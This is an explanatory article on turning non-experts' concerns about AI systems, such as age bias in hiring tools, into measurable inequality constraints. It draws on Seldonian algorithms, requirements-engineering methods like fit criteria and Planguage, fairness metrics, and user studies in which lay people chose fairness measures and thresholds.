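# Eliciting constraints on AI behavior from non-experts as measurable inequalities

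## What a measurable constraint on an AI system consists of

A behavioral constraint states what an AI system must not do by setting a limit that a measured quantity may not exceed. The people who know what a system must not do are often non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning or statistics, though they may be experts in medicine, lending, hiring or their own circumstances. They express this knowledge in ordinary sentences. Elicitation draws out what a person wants through questions, choices, comparisons or examples. Eliciting a behavioral constraint succeeds only if it produces an inequality that someone can check against data.

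Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants to interview, and someone demands that "the screening tool must not shut out older applicants". Few people would object to this demand, but it is too vague to test. A tool that invites no one over 60 clearly violates it. It is unclear whether a tool also violates it by inviting older applicants half as often as younger ones, when fewer of the older ones hold a license that the job requires.

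Derek Mobley and four other plaintiffs over 40 are suing Workday, a maker of human resources software, over something close to this demand. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a suit that other affected people may join. More than 15,000 people have joined. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reverse that decision. Its objections, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), concern most of the parts that a checkable version of the demand would need.

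A measurable constraint needs a behavior to count, a population and a comparison. The group Mobley proposed, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), consists of applicants who "were denied employment recommendations". The court's test counts a different event, whether Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened a person. Workday argues that there is no evidence this happened to most of those who joined, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The population here is applicants aged 40 and over, though "older" could also begin at 50. For the comparison, Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is probably a weak comparison, since a list of rejections doesn't count the people who got through.

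The data source may be the worst problem. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery (the pretrial exchange of evidence) did not include ages. All of this is one party's argument, and the judge hears the motions on March 9, 2027. But if the data do lack ages, nobody could use them to compare older and younger applicants, whatever the formula. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes the same obstacle for group comparisons in general.

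The constraint also needs two numbers, a threshold and a failure probability. The threshold is the largest amount of the unwanted behavior that the constraint allows, say a gap of ten percentage points between the age groups. The failure probability is the largest accepted chance that a procedure approves a system that violates the constraint. This chance can't be zero, because any check uses a limited number of applicants, and an unlucky sample can make a tool that violates the constraint appear to meet it.

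### The general form

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper in *Science*, fit all of this into one line:

$$\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta$$

$D$ is the whole set of past records. It is the only random quantity in the formula, in the sense that another year's applicants would have produced different records. The machine learning algorithm $a$ takes in a data set and returns a trained model, so $a(D)$ is the model trained on $D$. The measure $g$ assigns a number to each model. By convention, a model behaves acceptably when $g$ is at most 0 and undesirably when $g$ is above 0. $\delta$ is the failure probability, so the formula means that the algorithm returns an acceptable model with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

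$g$ encodes the behavior, the population, the comparison and the threshold. If the concern is a gap between two groups and the threshold is ten points, $g$ is the gap minus 0.10. The sign is a convention that not everyone follows. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes $g$ as a measure of undesirable behavior and then requires it to be at least 0, so anyone who borrows a formula should check the direction of the inequality.

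The threshold and $\delta$ are easy to confuse because both can be probabilities. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a model classifies tumors, and a user might set $g$ to be at most 0 exactly when the model calls no more than 0.1% of malignant tumors benign. The threshold is 0.1%, which limits errors across patients. If $\delta$ is 5% and the algorithm is run on many different training sets, at most about 5% of the runs should return a model that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumors.

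Even this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the formula counts No Solution Found as acceptable, and an algorithm may give that answer when it cannot show from the data that the constraint is met. Suppose an algorithm gives that answer for 90 of every 100 data sets, returns a model that meets the constraint for 6, and returns one that violates it for 4. It satisfies the formula with $\delta = 0.05$, even though 40% of the models it returns violate the constraint. Each constraint also has its own $\delta$, so with five constraints at 5% each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%, unless the user combines them into a single $g$.

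A constraint does not demand certainty, because an algorithm held to that standard would have to answer No Solution Found every time. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, states that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur.

### Who supplies which part

A machine learning algorithm usually searches for the model that scores best on some objective, such as accuracy. Under this approach, a user who also wants to prevent a certain behavior has to add a penalty for it to the objective and work out how heavy the penalty should be. The behavior persists if the penalty is too light, and the model becomes needlessly inaccurate if it is too heavy. The right weight depends on the data, so finding it takes analysis that a doctor or a hiring manager cannot do.

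Thomas and colleagues move that burden to the person who designs the algorithm. The user says what is undesirable and how large a failure probability is tolerable. The designer must supply an interface for specifying these constraints and a method that respects them. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets its constraints in this way Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, or quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but not strictly true statistical assumptions. Their own algorithms train on one part of the data and run a safety test on the rest.

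The interface matters more for non-experts. The framework doesn't prescribe one, but it does require that users not need to know the value of $g$ for any model, let alone which settings inside a model cause harm. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the research group's plain-language account, describes one interface in which the user types an expression such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, where FN is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the system rejects. In another, built for insulin dosing, a medical researcher only marks which past records show dangerously low blood sugar. The group's UMass Amherst tutorial adds a third, in which the user supplies a way to estimate $g$ from data. The first and third are hardly suitable for someone who doesn't know statistics, and the group calls designing better interfaces an important new research area.

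Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to three small language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, defining $g$ as the expected harmfulness of the model's responses minus a tolerance. To measure harmfulness, they used judgments from people who marked which of two responses was more harmful and didn't have to write any formulas. A second model learned from these choices to give each response a harm score. The guarantee therefore covers this score, which is only as accurate as the second model's estimate of what those people meant by harmful.

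Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not give machines a notion of morality or human-like values, and that it does not avoid undesirable behavior the user never considered. It addresses the narrower case in which users knew what they did not want but had no effective way to specify it. No Solution Found is also useful only where there is a fallback, such as the treatment a patient already receives. They concede that the formulation may not be viable where the algorithm has to produce a decision. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate a model that somebody else has trained. Most employers who buy screening software are using a model of the second kind. They can still compute $g$ from the tool's decisions, but they do not get the algorithm's guarantee.

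A more basic gap here is that the method enforces a constraint on any $g$ the interface accepts, even one that measures the wrong thing.

### One demand, four measures

In an invented example, a screening tool handles 1,000 applications, 400 from people aged 50 or over and 600 from younger people. Of the older applicants, 200 are qualified, and the tool invites 100 of them and 20 unqualified ones. Of the younger applicants, 400 are qualified, and it invites 260 of them and 40 unqualified ones. This example takes the counts at face value, though 1,000 applications may be too few to establish anything about the tool.

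| Measure | Aged 50 or over | Younger | Gap | g with a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of the group invited) | 120 of 400 = 30% | 300 of 600 = 50% | 20 points | +0.10 |
| False negative rate (share of the qualified rejected) | 100 of 200 = 50% | 140 of 400 = 35% | 15 points | +0.05 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified invited) | 20 of 200 = 10% | 40 of 200 = 20% | 10 points | 0 |
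| Share of the invited who are qualified | 100 of 120 = 83% | 260 of 300 = 87% | 3 points | −0.07 |

Each row is a fair reading of "must not shut out older applicants". Someone concerned with access will look at the selection rate, while someone thinking of a capable 58-year-old whom the tool rejected will look at the false negative rate. The false positive rate matters to someone who objects that the tool gives weak younger candidates a chance it denies to weak older ones. The last row measures whether an invitation means the same thing in both groups. With the same threshold for every measure, the tool fails the first two, narrowly passes the third and passes the fourth by a wide margin.

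The choice of threshold can also change whether a tool passes. Thomas and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.2 in false negative rates in their experiments, as an illustration. At that threshold, this tool would also pass on the second row. Every gap in the table is an absolute value, so it would count equally against a tool that favored older applicants, a case the original demand didn't cover.

Researchers call these comparisons fairness metrics, meaning formulas that compare how a system treats groups or similar individuals, and have named several of them. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Real data almost never satisfy these equalities exactly. Thomas and colleagues turn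 them into constraints by subtracting a tolerance from the size of the violation, as in the table.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. They objected that it permits careless selection in one group. The tool above could reach parity by inviting 80 more unqualified older applicants, which would raise the older group's selection rate to 50% but still leave out the same 100 qualified older people. They also objected that demographic parity forbids perfect selection whenever the groups differ in the outcome. A tool that invited every qualified applicant and no one else would select 50% of the older group and 67% of the younger, a gap of 17 points.

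Equal opportunity may not be what older applicants want. It takes the label "qualified" as given, and an employer rarely learns how a person it rejected would have done the job. If past managers underrated older workers, the label reflects their judgment, and a tool with identical false negative rates for older and younger applicants may repeat it. By contrast, measuring the selection rate requires only the decision and the applicant's age.

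Requiring both equalized odds and equal selection rates can create a conflict. Suppose the tool satisfies equalized odds exactly by inviting a share $t$ of qualified people and a share $f$ of unqualified people in both age groups. Half of the older group and two thirds of the younger are qualified, so the selection rates differ by $(t - f)/6$. They are equal only if $t = f$, which means the tool invites qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Allowing some difference in selection rates eases the conflict. With $t$ at 60% and $f$ at 15%, the gap is 7.5 percentage points, which is within a ten-point threshold.

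Counterfactual fairness cannot be calculated from a table of counts. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In their example, a car insurer charges more for red cars, and people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. The insurer overcharges these people even though it never looks at race. Detecting this requires a causal model, which is an explicit set of assumptions about what influences what.

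Descriptions of counterfactual fairness differ in a way that matters a lot for age. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* explains it as changing a loan applicant's race or gender while all other attributes stay constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the group attribute does not cause. If a 58-year-old applicant is changed to 30, the graduation date and the length of the work history have to change too, because otherwise the result would describe a person who could not exist. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects a claim that the metric amounts to demographic parity, since counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and causes, while demographic parity concerns only group frequencies. Counterfactual fairness can still be written as an inequality, with $g$ as the share of applicants whose result would change,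 minus a threshold, but whoever approves that constraint also approves the causal assumptions behind it.

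## Turning a concern into a testable requirement

Before anyone can choose among these measures, someone has to turn "must not shut out older applicants" into a statement specific enough to measure. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They call this work requirements engineering, which means finding out and recording what a system must do.

Customers' demands are often vague. *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* (Glinz, 2008) gives the example of a customer who asks for "a highly available system". The customer may mean around the clock while the developers understand 23 hours per working day, so the system falls short. Or the developers may build far more than the customer needs, at extra cost. If the customer and developers disagree about whether the system is good enough, they have no criterion for settling the dispute.

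The usual remedy is a fit criterion, a measurable test of whether a system meets a requirement. *Volere Requirements Specification Template* (Robertson and Robertson, 2007) includes one with every requirement, along with a description and a rationale. In one example, the description is that the product shall be a hand-held device, and the rationale is that the market is hikers and mountain climbers. The fit criterion is a weight of at most 300 grams, no dimension over 15 centimeters and no external power source.

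The rationale helps expose what Robertson and Robertson call false constraints, which are really solutions. "The tool must not see applicants' ages" is probably one of these. If it is meant to keep older applicants from losing out, hiding their ages may achieve very little, because graduation dates reveal roughly the same thing.

Robertson and Robertson also say that if no one can find a fit criterion for a requirement, the requirement is either ambiguous or poorly understood. This rule is useful mainly as a diagnosis, because the engineer then knows to go back to the person with more questions. But it is easy to write a fit criterion that leaves the test undecided. Another of their fit criteria requires radio signals to be "audible and understandable by all drivers", and someone would still have to decide how to test understanding. They also make the much stronger claim that all requirements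 can be measured, which Glinz disputes.

### A project without success criteria

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI project that ran for more than a year without this step. The team was building a classifier to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, which held over 60,000 proposals. Nobody had written a specification, so the researchers reconstructed one from 43 documents and pieces of code dating from January 2025 to March 2026, then interviewed six people involved in the project.

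They arrived at 95 requirements and criteria. The team had explicitly stated only 38 of these in an issue or a meeting note. It had stated none of the 17 success criteria, which are the conditions that would make the project worthwhile. It had recorded more than half of its criteria for accepting a deliverable, but these were mostly operational checks and technical metrics. One political scientist on the project expected "a high hit rate" and admitted that the team hadn't defined what that would be. A software engineer noticed that showing people the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, did not tell them what the result meant. Domain experts who looked at a sample judged it "still very far off", but nobody had specified how close it needed to be.

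The more useful finding for elicitation is that people who could not say what makes a category useful could reject a bad one when they saw it. After several people had handled a list of categories and it seemed nearly finished, the business side rejected it as not at all what they wanted. During an interview, a former government director looked at a table of results and asked whether the system really accepted only one tag per proposal. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that experiment reports include a field for requirements the experiment revealed. They also suggest agreeing early with domain experts on a sample to review and an explicit threshold for accepting the result.

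The study covers one project, and its first author, an engineer on the team, conducted the interviews and most of the analysis. The researchers interviewed no citizens. The study also can't show that written criteria would have produced a better classifier. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a team can simply ask people for their criteria at the start and write down the answers.

### From an incident to a fit criterion

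If people react to concrete cases better than they state general criteria, an interviewer should begin with a case. Suppose a careers adviser brings the complaint about the screening tool. The interview could go like this:

1. Ask for a concrete incident. The adviser remembers a 58-year-old client who held the license that the job required, applied late at night and received a rejection eleven minutes later.
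2. Ask who else this harms, and when. The adviser says it harms qualified people of about 50 and over, at the first screening, before any recruiter has read the application.
3. State the goal. A qualified applicant aged 50 or over should be as likely to get an interview as a qualified younger one.
4. Ask what would count as evidence of failure. One rejection would not convince the adviser, but a tool that turned away a clearly larger share of the qualified older applicants would.
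5. Write the fit criterion. In any quarter, the false negative rate for applicants aged 50 or over exceeds the rate for younger applicants by no more than ten percentage points.

The tool in the screening example, with its gap of 15 points, fails this criterion.

The fourth question contributes most to the requirement because its answer contains a comparison. The adviser has chosen a false negative rate without hearing the term. The ten points are a placeholder, since the adviser only said "clearly larger".

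The interviewer should also read back to the adviser how the fit criterion differs from the original demand. It covers only qualified applicants, and it is one-sided, so a tool that heavily favored older people would pass. The first incident also strongly influences which measure the interview produces. An adviser who began with a workshop of 30 older job seekers, none of whom got a job interview anywhere, might well have arrived at the selection rate. Collecting several incidents before writing anything is safer. The sequence combines practices from several methods, and the Brazilian study supports only its starting point.

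### Recording the requirement in Planguage

A one-sentence requirement leaves out much of what a tester needs to know, such as who decides which applicants are qualified. The consultant Tom Gilb developed Planguage, a specification language with named fields for such details. *How to Quantify Quality* (Gilb, 2005) puts the scale at the center of an entry, defining what to measure and in what units. A meter is a practical method of measuring on that scale, and one scale can have several.

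The other main fields are points on the scale. Past records an earlier level as a benchmark, Fail marks the unacceptable level, and Goal marks the target level. Square brackets contain when, where and to whom a number applies, and an arrow points to the number's source.

Gilb advises people to reuse or adapt an existing scale before inventing one, and then to improve it after early feedback. For "environmentally friendly", his first usable scale is the percentage of a specified thing, such as water, that specified changes destroy or reduce in a given place and period. As an alternative, he offers five narrower scales, including the number of free-roaming predators per square kilometer. Splitting a vague quality like this is often the only way to measure it, but someone then has to check that the parts together still represent the original concern.

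The names of the levels vary. Karl Wiegers and Joy Beatty, in Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*, use Goal for the minimum acceptable level, whereas Gilb keeps a separate Fail level below his goal. In the entry below for the screening example, Minimum is the level the tool must reach.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tag | Screening.Age.QualifiedRejected |
| Ambition | The screening tool must not shut out qualified older applicants. |
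| Scale | False negative rate of applicants aged 50 or over minus that of younger applicants, in percentage points, for a defined [Job] in a defined [Period] |
| Meter | Two recruiters who see neither the ages nor the tool's decisions label each application as qualified or unqualified. An analyst compares the labels with the tool's log. |
| Past [latest 1,000 applications] | 15 points ← recruiters' labels and tool's log |
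| Minimum [every quarter] | No more than 10 points ← placeholder, until the employer and older applicants agree on a limit |
| Goal [end of next year] | No more than 5 points ← hiring manager |
| Qualified | Holds the required license and meets every other requirement in the job advertisement |
| Rejected | Receives no interview invitation within 30 days of applying |

The Minimum line is the behavioral constraint. The Goal line is a level developers can aim for, but missing it would not make the tool unacceptable. None of these accounts of Planguage includes a standard field for the failure probability, so someone has to specify that probability before running a statistical test.

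Writing the meter down also shows how much time the measurement takes. If each application takes five minutes to label, 1,000 of them take each recruiter about 83 hours. The definition of "rejected" prevents another kind of dispute. Wiegers and Beatty describe a report that must appear within 8 seconds, where the user stops the clock when the whole report is on the screen and the developer stops it when the first part appears. Without that definition, an employer could say that it never rejected an applicant whom the screening tool had ranked so low that no recruiter looked at the application.

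A complete entry can still be wrong. In one of Gilb's own examples, the scale is the percentage of delivered goods that consumers return for repair or replacement. He sets the fail level at 40% and the goal at 50%, which he explains as 50% or more. Taken literally, the goal is for consumers to return at least half of the goods. This is surely a slip, but a reviewer who only checked that every field had a number would miss it.

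Wiegers and Beatty concede that Planguage entries are much bulkier than ordinary requirements and that the notation intimidates some people. A careers adviser should probably never have to fill one in, since the interviewer can do it and read the result back in ordinary sentences.

There is little evidence on whether such forms improve requirements. Molenaar and Dalpiaz asked practitioners about one in *An Industry-Driven Template for the Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements* (2026). Non-functional requirements cover qualities such as reliability, along with constraints on the system. Three practitioners at a large Dutch organization first tried two existing templates. They liked the freedom of the Volere form but found it hard to make a requirement specific or testable with it. The other template, which supplied sentences with blanks, was more specific, but they saw a risk that people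 would fill it in just for the sake of it.

Molenaar and Dalpiaz combined the two in a new template. In one completed example, the requirement "available 99.8% of the time during office hours" has the fit criterion that down time must not exceed 4.8 minutes per work week. They then interviewed seven practitioners, including the original three, and had each write an invented requirement with the template. Six said that the fit criteria let them make a requirement more specific and quantifiable, and all seven intended to use the template again. Only four agreed that the template could help practitioners overcome the difficulty of making requirements quantifiable, while two were neutral and one disagreed.

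The study did not examine whether the resulting requirements were any better. All the participants had at least four years of experience with requirements, so it provides very little evidence of how a loan officer or a job seeker would cope.

### Asking how the goal could fail

People usually write a fit criterion with normal conditions in mind. Van Lamsweerde and Letier argue in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal for this reason. For example, a scientific journal may want every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, or the request may have gone missing. Each of these conditions is an obstacle to the goal, and obstacle analysis means looking for such obstacles before the system is running.

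Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, defines an obstacle $O$ to a goal $G$ by two conditions, where $Dom$ stands for the known facts about the setting:

$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \qquad\qquad \{O, Dom\} \not\models \text{false}$$

The first means that, given those facts, the goal fails if the obstacle occurs. The second means that the obstacle is consistent with the facts, so it could happen.

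One way to find obstacles is to list the conditions the goal depends on and then suppose that each one is false. For a qualified 58-year-old to get an interview, the tool has to recognize the license, which it may not do if the license had a different name 30 years ago. The applicant also has to finish the online form. If the menu of graduation years begins in 1995, some older people will give up, and the 1,000 applications will not include theirs. The false negative rate will not reflect this obstacle, however low the threshold, so the employer needs a second measure that covers people who start the form.

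The next step is to estimate how much each obstacle matters. In Van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance service's standard requires an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. With illustrative figures, a crew is outside its familiar area 20% of the time, the GPS fails 10% of the time, and when both happen the crew gets lost 95% of the time. The chance of getting lost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Once traffic jams and breakdowns are included, a crew that has set out arrives late in about 4.3% of cases. That alone would be within the 5% allowed, but combined with delays in choosing and alerting an ambulance, it lowers the service's on-time rate to 92.8%, 2.2 points below the standard.

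Finally, people choose countermeasures. The service could send only ambulances from the same district, or send a second one when the first gets lost. It could also weaken the goal by requiring an ambulance to arrive only if it has not broken down. Van Lamsweerde lists weakening among the most frequently used tactics, but weakening a behavioral constraint deserves suspicion. For example, an employer who stopped counting applicants as qualified when the tool could not read their licenses might well close the gap in false negative rates without inviting anyone new.

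Obstacle analysis depends on people foreseeing problems, which is difficult with a system that has learned its behavior from data. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with failures found in testing. Its framework, REAL, is a loop in which engineers search for situations where the system violates a requirement, group the failures into obstacles, change something and test again. They may change the training data, the model or the surrounding system. They may also revise the requirement itself or the stated assumptions about where the system will operate.

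Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. The car consistently failed to detect children well enough to brake. A larger detection model was more accurate but slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. In normal weather, further training on 1,000 images of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero. A separate fix made the car start braking gently at 30% detection confidence and brake fully above 85%, which cut child collisions from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). The researchers then revised the requirement to include limits on visibility, numerical thresholds for delay and confidence, and graded guarantees for when the car was unsure.

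They count a failure only if it happens in a situation where the system is supposed to work. They treat 50% fog as such a situation and extreme fog as out of scope. Where they draw that line matters a great deal, because failures that are out of scope don't count. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, might say that résumés with a ten-year gap are out of scope, but applicants with such gaps would disagree.

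The braking trial involved no actual stakeholders, so it did not test how they would settle such a question. Bennaceur and colleagues also did not compare REAL with any other process, and they left fairness requirements to future work. The collision figures show that the repairs worked in simulation, but not that the framework leads people to better requirements.

### Concerns that should stay in words

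Concerns about dignity, respect and a fair hearing challenge the claim that all requirements can be measured. An applicant who says that the hiring tool treated people like spam is complaining about disrespect rather than a rate. If the employer measures respect with a satisfaction survey, politer rejection letters may raise the score even if nobody reads the applications more carefully.

Gilb takes the other side. Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* includes his principle that "bad numbers beat good words", because people can at least improve a poor number systematically. *Quantifying Quality* (2013), a set of slides on his method, applies this even to how moving a piece of music is, measured by the percentage of listeners who report a given emotion at a given strength. This measure counts reactions, so someone who cares about the music itself may say that it misses the point.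 The principle is also riskier when a company has an interest in the result, since the company can improve the bad number without fixing the problem.

Glinz objects to quantifying everything on more practical grounds. Under one international standard, making "user friendly" measurable takes 28 measures. For a website where untrained customers track their orders, even these would omit the share of attempts that fail or that customers abandon. Measuring only a few aspects can be worse than measuring none, because developers may neglect the others. Glinz would fully quantify a requirement where the risk of failing an important stakeholder is high. Other requirements can stay in words for people to inspect, refer to an example, or be only partly quantified.

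Glinz illustrates this with a volunteer service that drives elderly and disabled people to appointments. A deaf user wants "immediate confirmation in most cases", which could become confirmation in less than 30 seconds in at least 90% of cases. A 76-year-old user wants the system to be "very simple and easy to use". Glinz leaves this requirement in words and has selected users try a prototype.

His reasoning still supports quantifying much of what a hiring tool does. He asks for less quantification where the parties trust each other and share an understanding, but rejected applicants and a software vendor hardly do. However, he also weighs a requirement by the importance of the stakeholder who states it, so an employer using his method could rank rejected applicants as minor stakeholders and leave their concerns vague.

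Procedural checks can capture part of a fair hearing: whether the applicant received a reason specific to the application, whether the applicant could correct a mistake, and whether somebody with the authority to reverse the decision read the appeal. The last check leads to a fit criterion that such a person reads at least 98% of appeals within 14 days. Here $g$ is the share of appeals not read within 14 days minus 0.02, and the criterion is met when $g \le 0$, so up to six of 300 appeals can miss the deadline.

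The check would catch an employer who ignores appeals, but it would not catch a reviewer who opens each one and upholds the rejection within 20 seconds. It measures whether reviewers read appeals, which is only a proxy for whether they listen. "Reviewers must consider what the applicant says" should therefore stay in words, and a panel that includes former applicants could judge it by reading a sample of appeals and replies. Glinz defends this kind of inspection, pointing out that some standard software metrics already rely on asking users for their opinions. The drawback is that no algorithm can enforce the sentence or attach a failure probability to it.

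## Letting people choose the quantity to be limited

The careers adviser arrived at a false negative rate without comparing it with another measure. A more direct method is to explain several measures and let the person pick. People can then see what they are rejecting, but their choice depends on which measures are offered and how the interface presents them. Lay people favored a different measure in each of three studies, from 2019, 2021 and 2026.

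### What the interface has to show

A plain definition is rarely enough, because most fairness metrics sound reasonable in one sentence. Few people would object to "qualified people in both groups should have the same chance", which describes equal opportunity. The interface should also say what each metric permits. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, points out that a system can satisfy equal opportunity and still leave a gap in representation when the groups differ a lot in size. In the screening example, a tool that invited 65% of the qualified applicants in each age group would satisfy equal opportunity while inviting 130 older people and 260 younger ones. Someone who mainly wants more older people at interviews should know this before choosing.

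People also need to see how the metric applies to actual cases. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for loan applicants. A user who picks gender and equal opportunity sees a definition, a bar chart, the calculation and an icon for every applicant, sorted by gender, real credit and predicted credit. Applicants whose real credit is bad appear in a gray area, which is a good way to show that the metric leaves them out.

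Researchers have ordered the questions in different ways. Luo and colleagues asked whom to protect, then by which metric, then up to what limit, and finally let people revise their priorities. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) began with pairs of individual cases and ended with group totals. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, a follow-up to the loan study, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) had people say what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. None of them compared different orders. The follow-up's order is probably the safest for writing a constraint, because it records the person's concern before they see any metrics.

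### The credit-rating study

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people with no training in AI. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, assessing a model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit. The data came from the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records and 20 features, such as age, savings and whether the applicant has a telephone. Participants could explore 200 of the records.

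The analysis covers 26 of the 30 people. The other four thought fairness meant judging everyone on their ability to repay, which is a view about the model's inputs, and the interface only handled views about its outputs.

Participants first chose the features on which the model must not discriminate. They each chose between 1 and 11 features, with an average of 6.15. Gender and foreign-worker status each got 21 votes and age got 20. AI experts usually check these three features in this dataset. But 15 people also chose the telephone, 12 chose the number of dependents and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Only the amount of credit got no votes. Many participants wanted to prevent discrimination based on any feature that seemed irrelevant to repayment, whether or not the law protects it.

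For each feature, they then chose a metric from nine options. These included the four measures from the screening example, equalized odds, and counterfactual fairness. Two others were conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates among people who share a relevant trait such as their job, and consistency, which checks whether similar applicants get similar predictions. The ninth option was to describe a custom metric.

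Participants made 128 of these choices. They picked counterfactual fairness 31 times, a custom metric 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics that experts use most. But they chose conditional statistical parity, which also compares selection rates, 18 times, so they seem to have objected to comparing those rates without regard to people's circumstances.

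The popularity of counterfactual fairness also needs careful interpretation. The interface changed one feature and held all the others constant, a simpler test that Kusner and colleagues' definition rules out. A hiring tool that used work history to screen out older people could pass this simpler test.

Twenty of the 26 participants switched metrics between features. One used consistency for credit history, a custom metric for the loan's purpose, equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. Participants often chose counterfactual fairness for age and telephone because they thought these facts were irrelevant and should have no influence. For foreign workers, they most often chose equalized odds, often because it covers both qualified and unqualified applicants. A team that asks for one metric and applies it to every group would miss these distinctions.

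The 28 custom metrics came from only ten participants, one of whom used the same three-part combination for eight features. Most of the custom metrics combined metrics already on the menu, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

Finally, participants set a threshold for each pairing, defined as the largest acceptable deviation from a perfect score. The averages for the commonest pairings were strict:

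| Feature and metric | People who chose it | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 10% that AI developers commonly allow and a legal benchmark of 20%. The participants were probably stricter, but it is hard to say by how much because the percentages measure different things. The 20% comes from a ratio of selection rates rather than a difference between them, and the percentages in the table also differ in meaning. For counterfactual fairness, 6% means that changing the person's age is allowed to alter the prediction for up to 6% of applicants, whereas for equalized odds, 3.2% is the limit on the larger of two gaps between groups. The limits also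 varied a lot between individuals. One person allowed 0.5% for every feature, and another allowed 40% for gender.

Each average comes from only three to six people, and 18 of the 26 participants were in their twenties. The dataset is also old and small. Only 15 of the 200 applicants shown were women who had been in their jobs for more than four years, so changing one prediction would move that group's selection rate by almost seven points. Most of the thresholds were smaller than that, so it would be hard to tell from these data whether the model met them.

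The researchers deliberately did not tell participants whether the model would approve them, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it favors them. This removed one bias, but it also left participants with nothing to lose by choosing a strict threshold. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020), a study of how to pay crowdworkers, was designed to measure both kinds of preference in the same situation, because people's stated preferences often differ from their actual ones. Nobody has done this for the loan thresholds, so they are better read as starting positions than as limits people would keep if it meant giving something up.

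### Two earlier studies

Cheng and colleagues worked on a tool like the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses for phone reports of suspected child abuse. The tool estimates the risk to the child, and a call screener decides whether to investigate. The researchers interviewed 12 people by video for about 90 minutes each. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, who are the people most exposed to the tool's mistakes.

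The interface had three views. One showed two cases side by side, a second arranged all cases by their similarity to a chosen case, and a third showed the tool's performance for whole groups. Participants could set how much each feature counted toward similarity, and they thought aloud throughout. They first judged 14 pairs of cases without seeing any predictions, saying which child the tool should prioritize or whether it should treat both equally. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was clearly more serious.

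During this first stage, the interviewer also asked whether the tool should follow each of three approaches to group fairness, using diagrams to explain two of them. The approaches were ignoring an attribute such as race (unawareness), labeling equal shares of each group as high risk (statistical parity, also called demographic parity), and having equal error rates in each group (equalized odds). Participants answered for five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. They approved equalized odds in 66.7% of answers, statistical parity in 43.3% and unawareness in 41.7%. These figures are less precise than they look because they come from only 12 people. Each person gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five attributes, so the 66.7% represents eight people. Participants also answered before they saw the group view, so they had no figures on how the tool treated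 each group.

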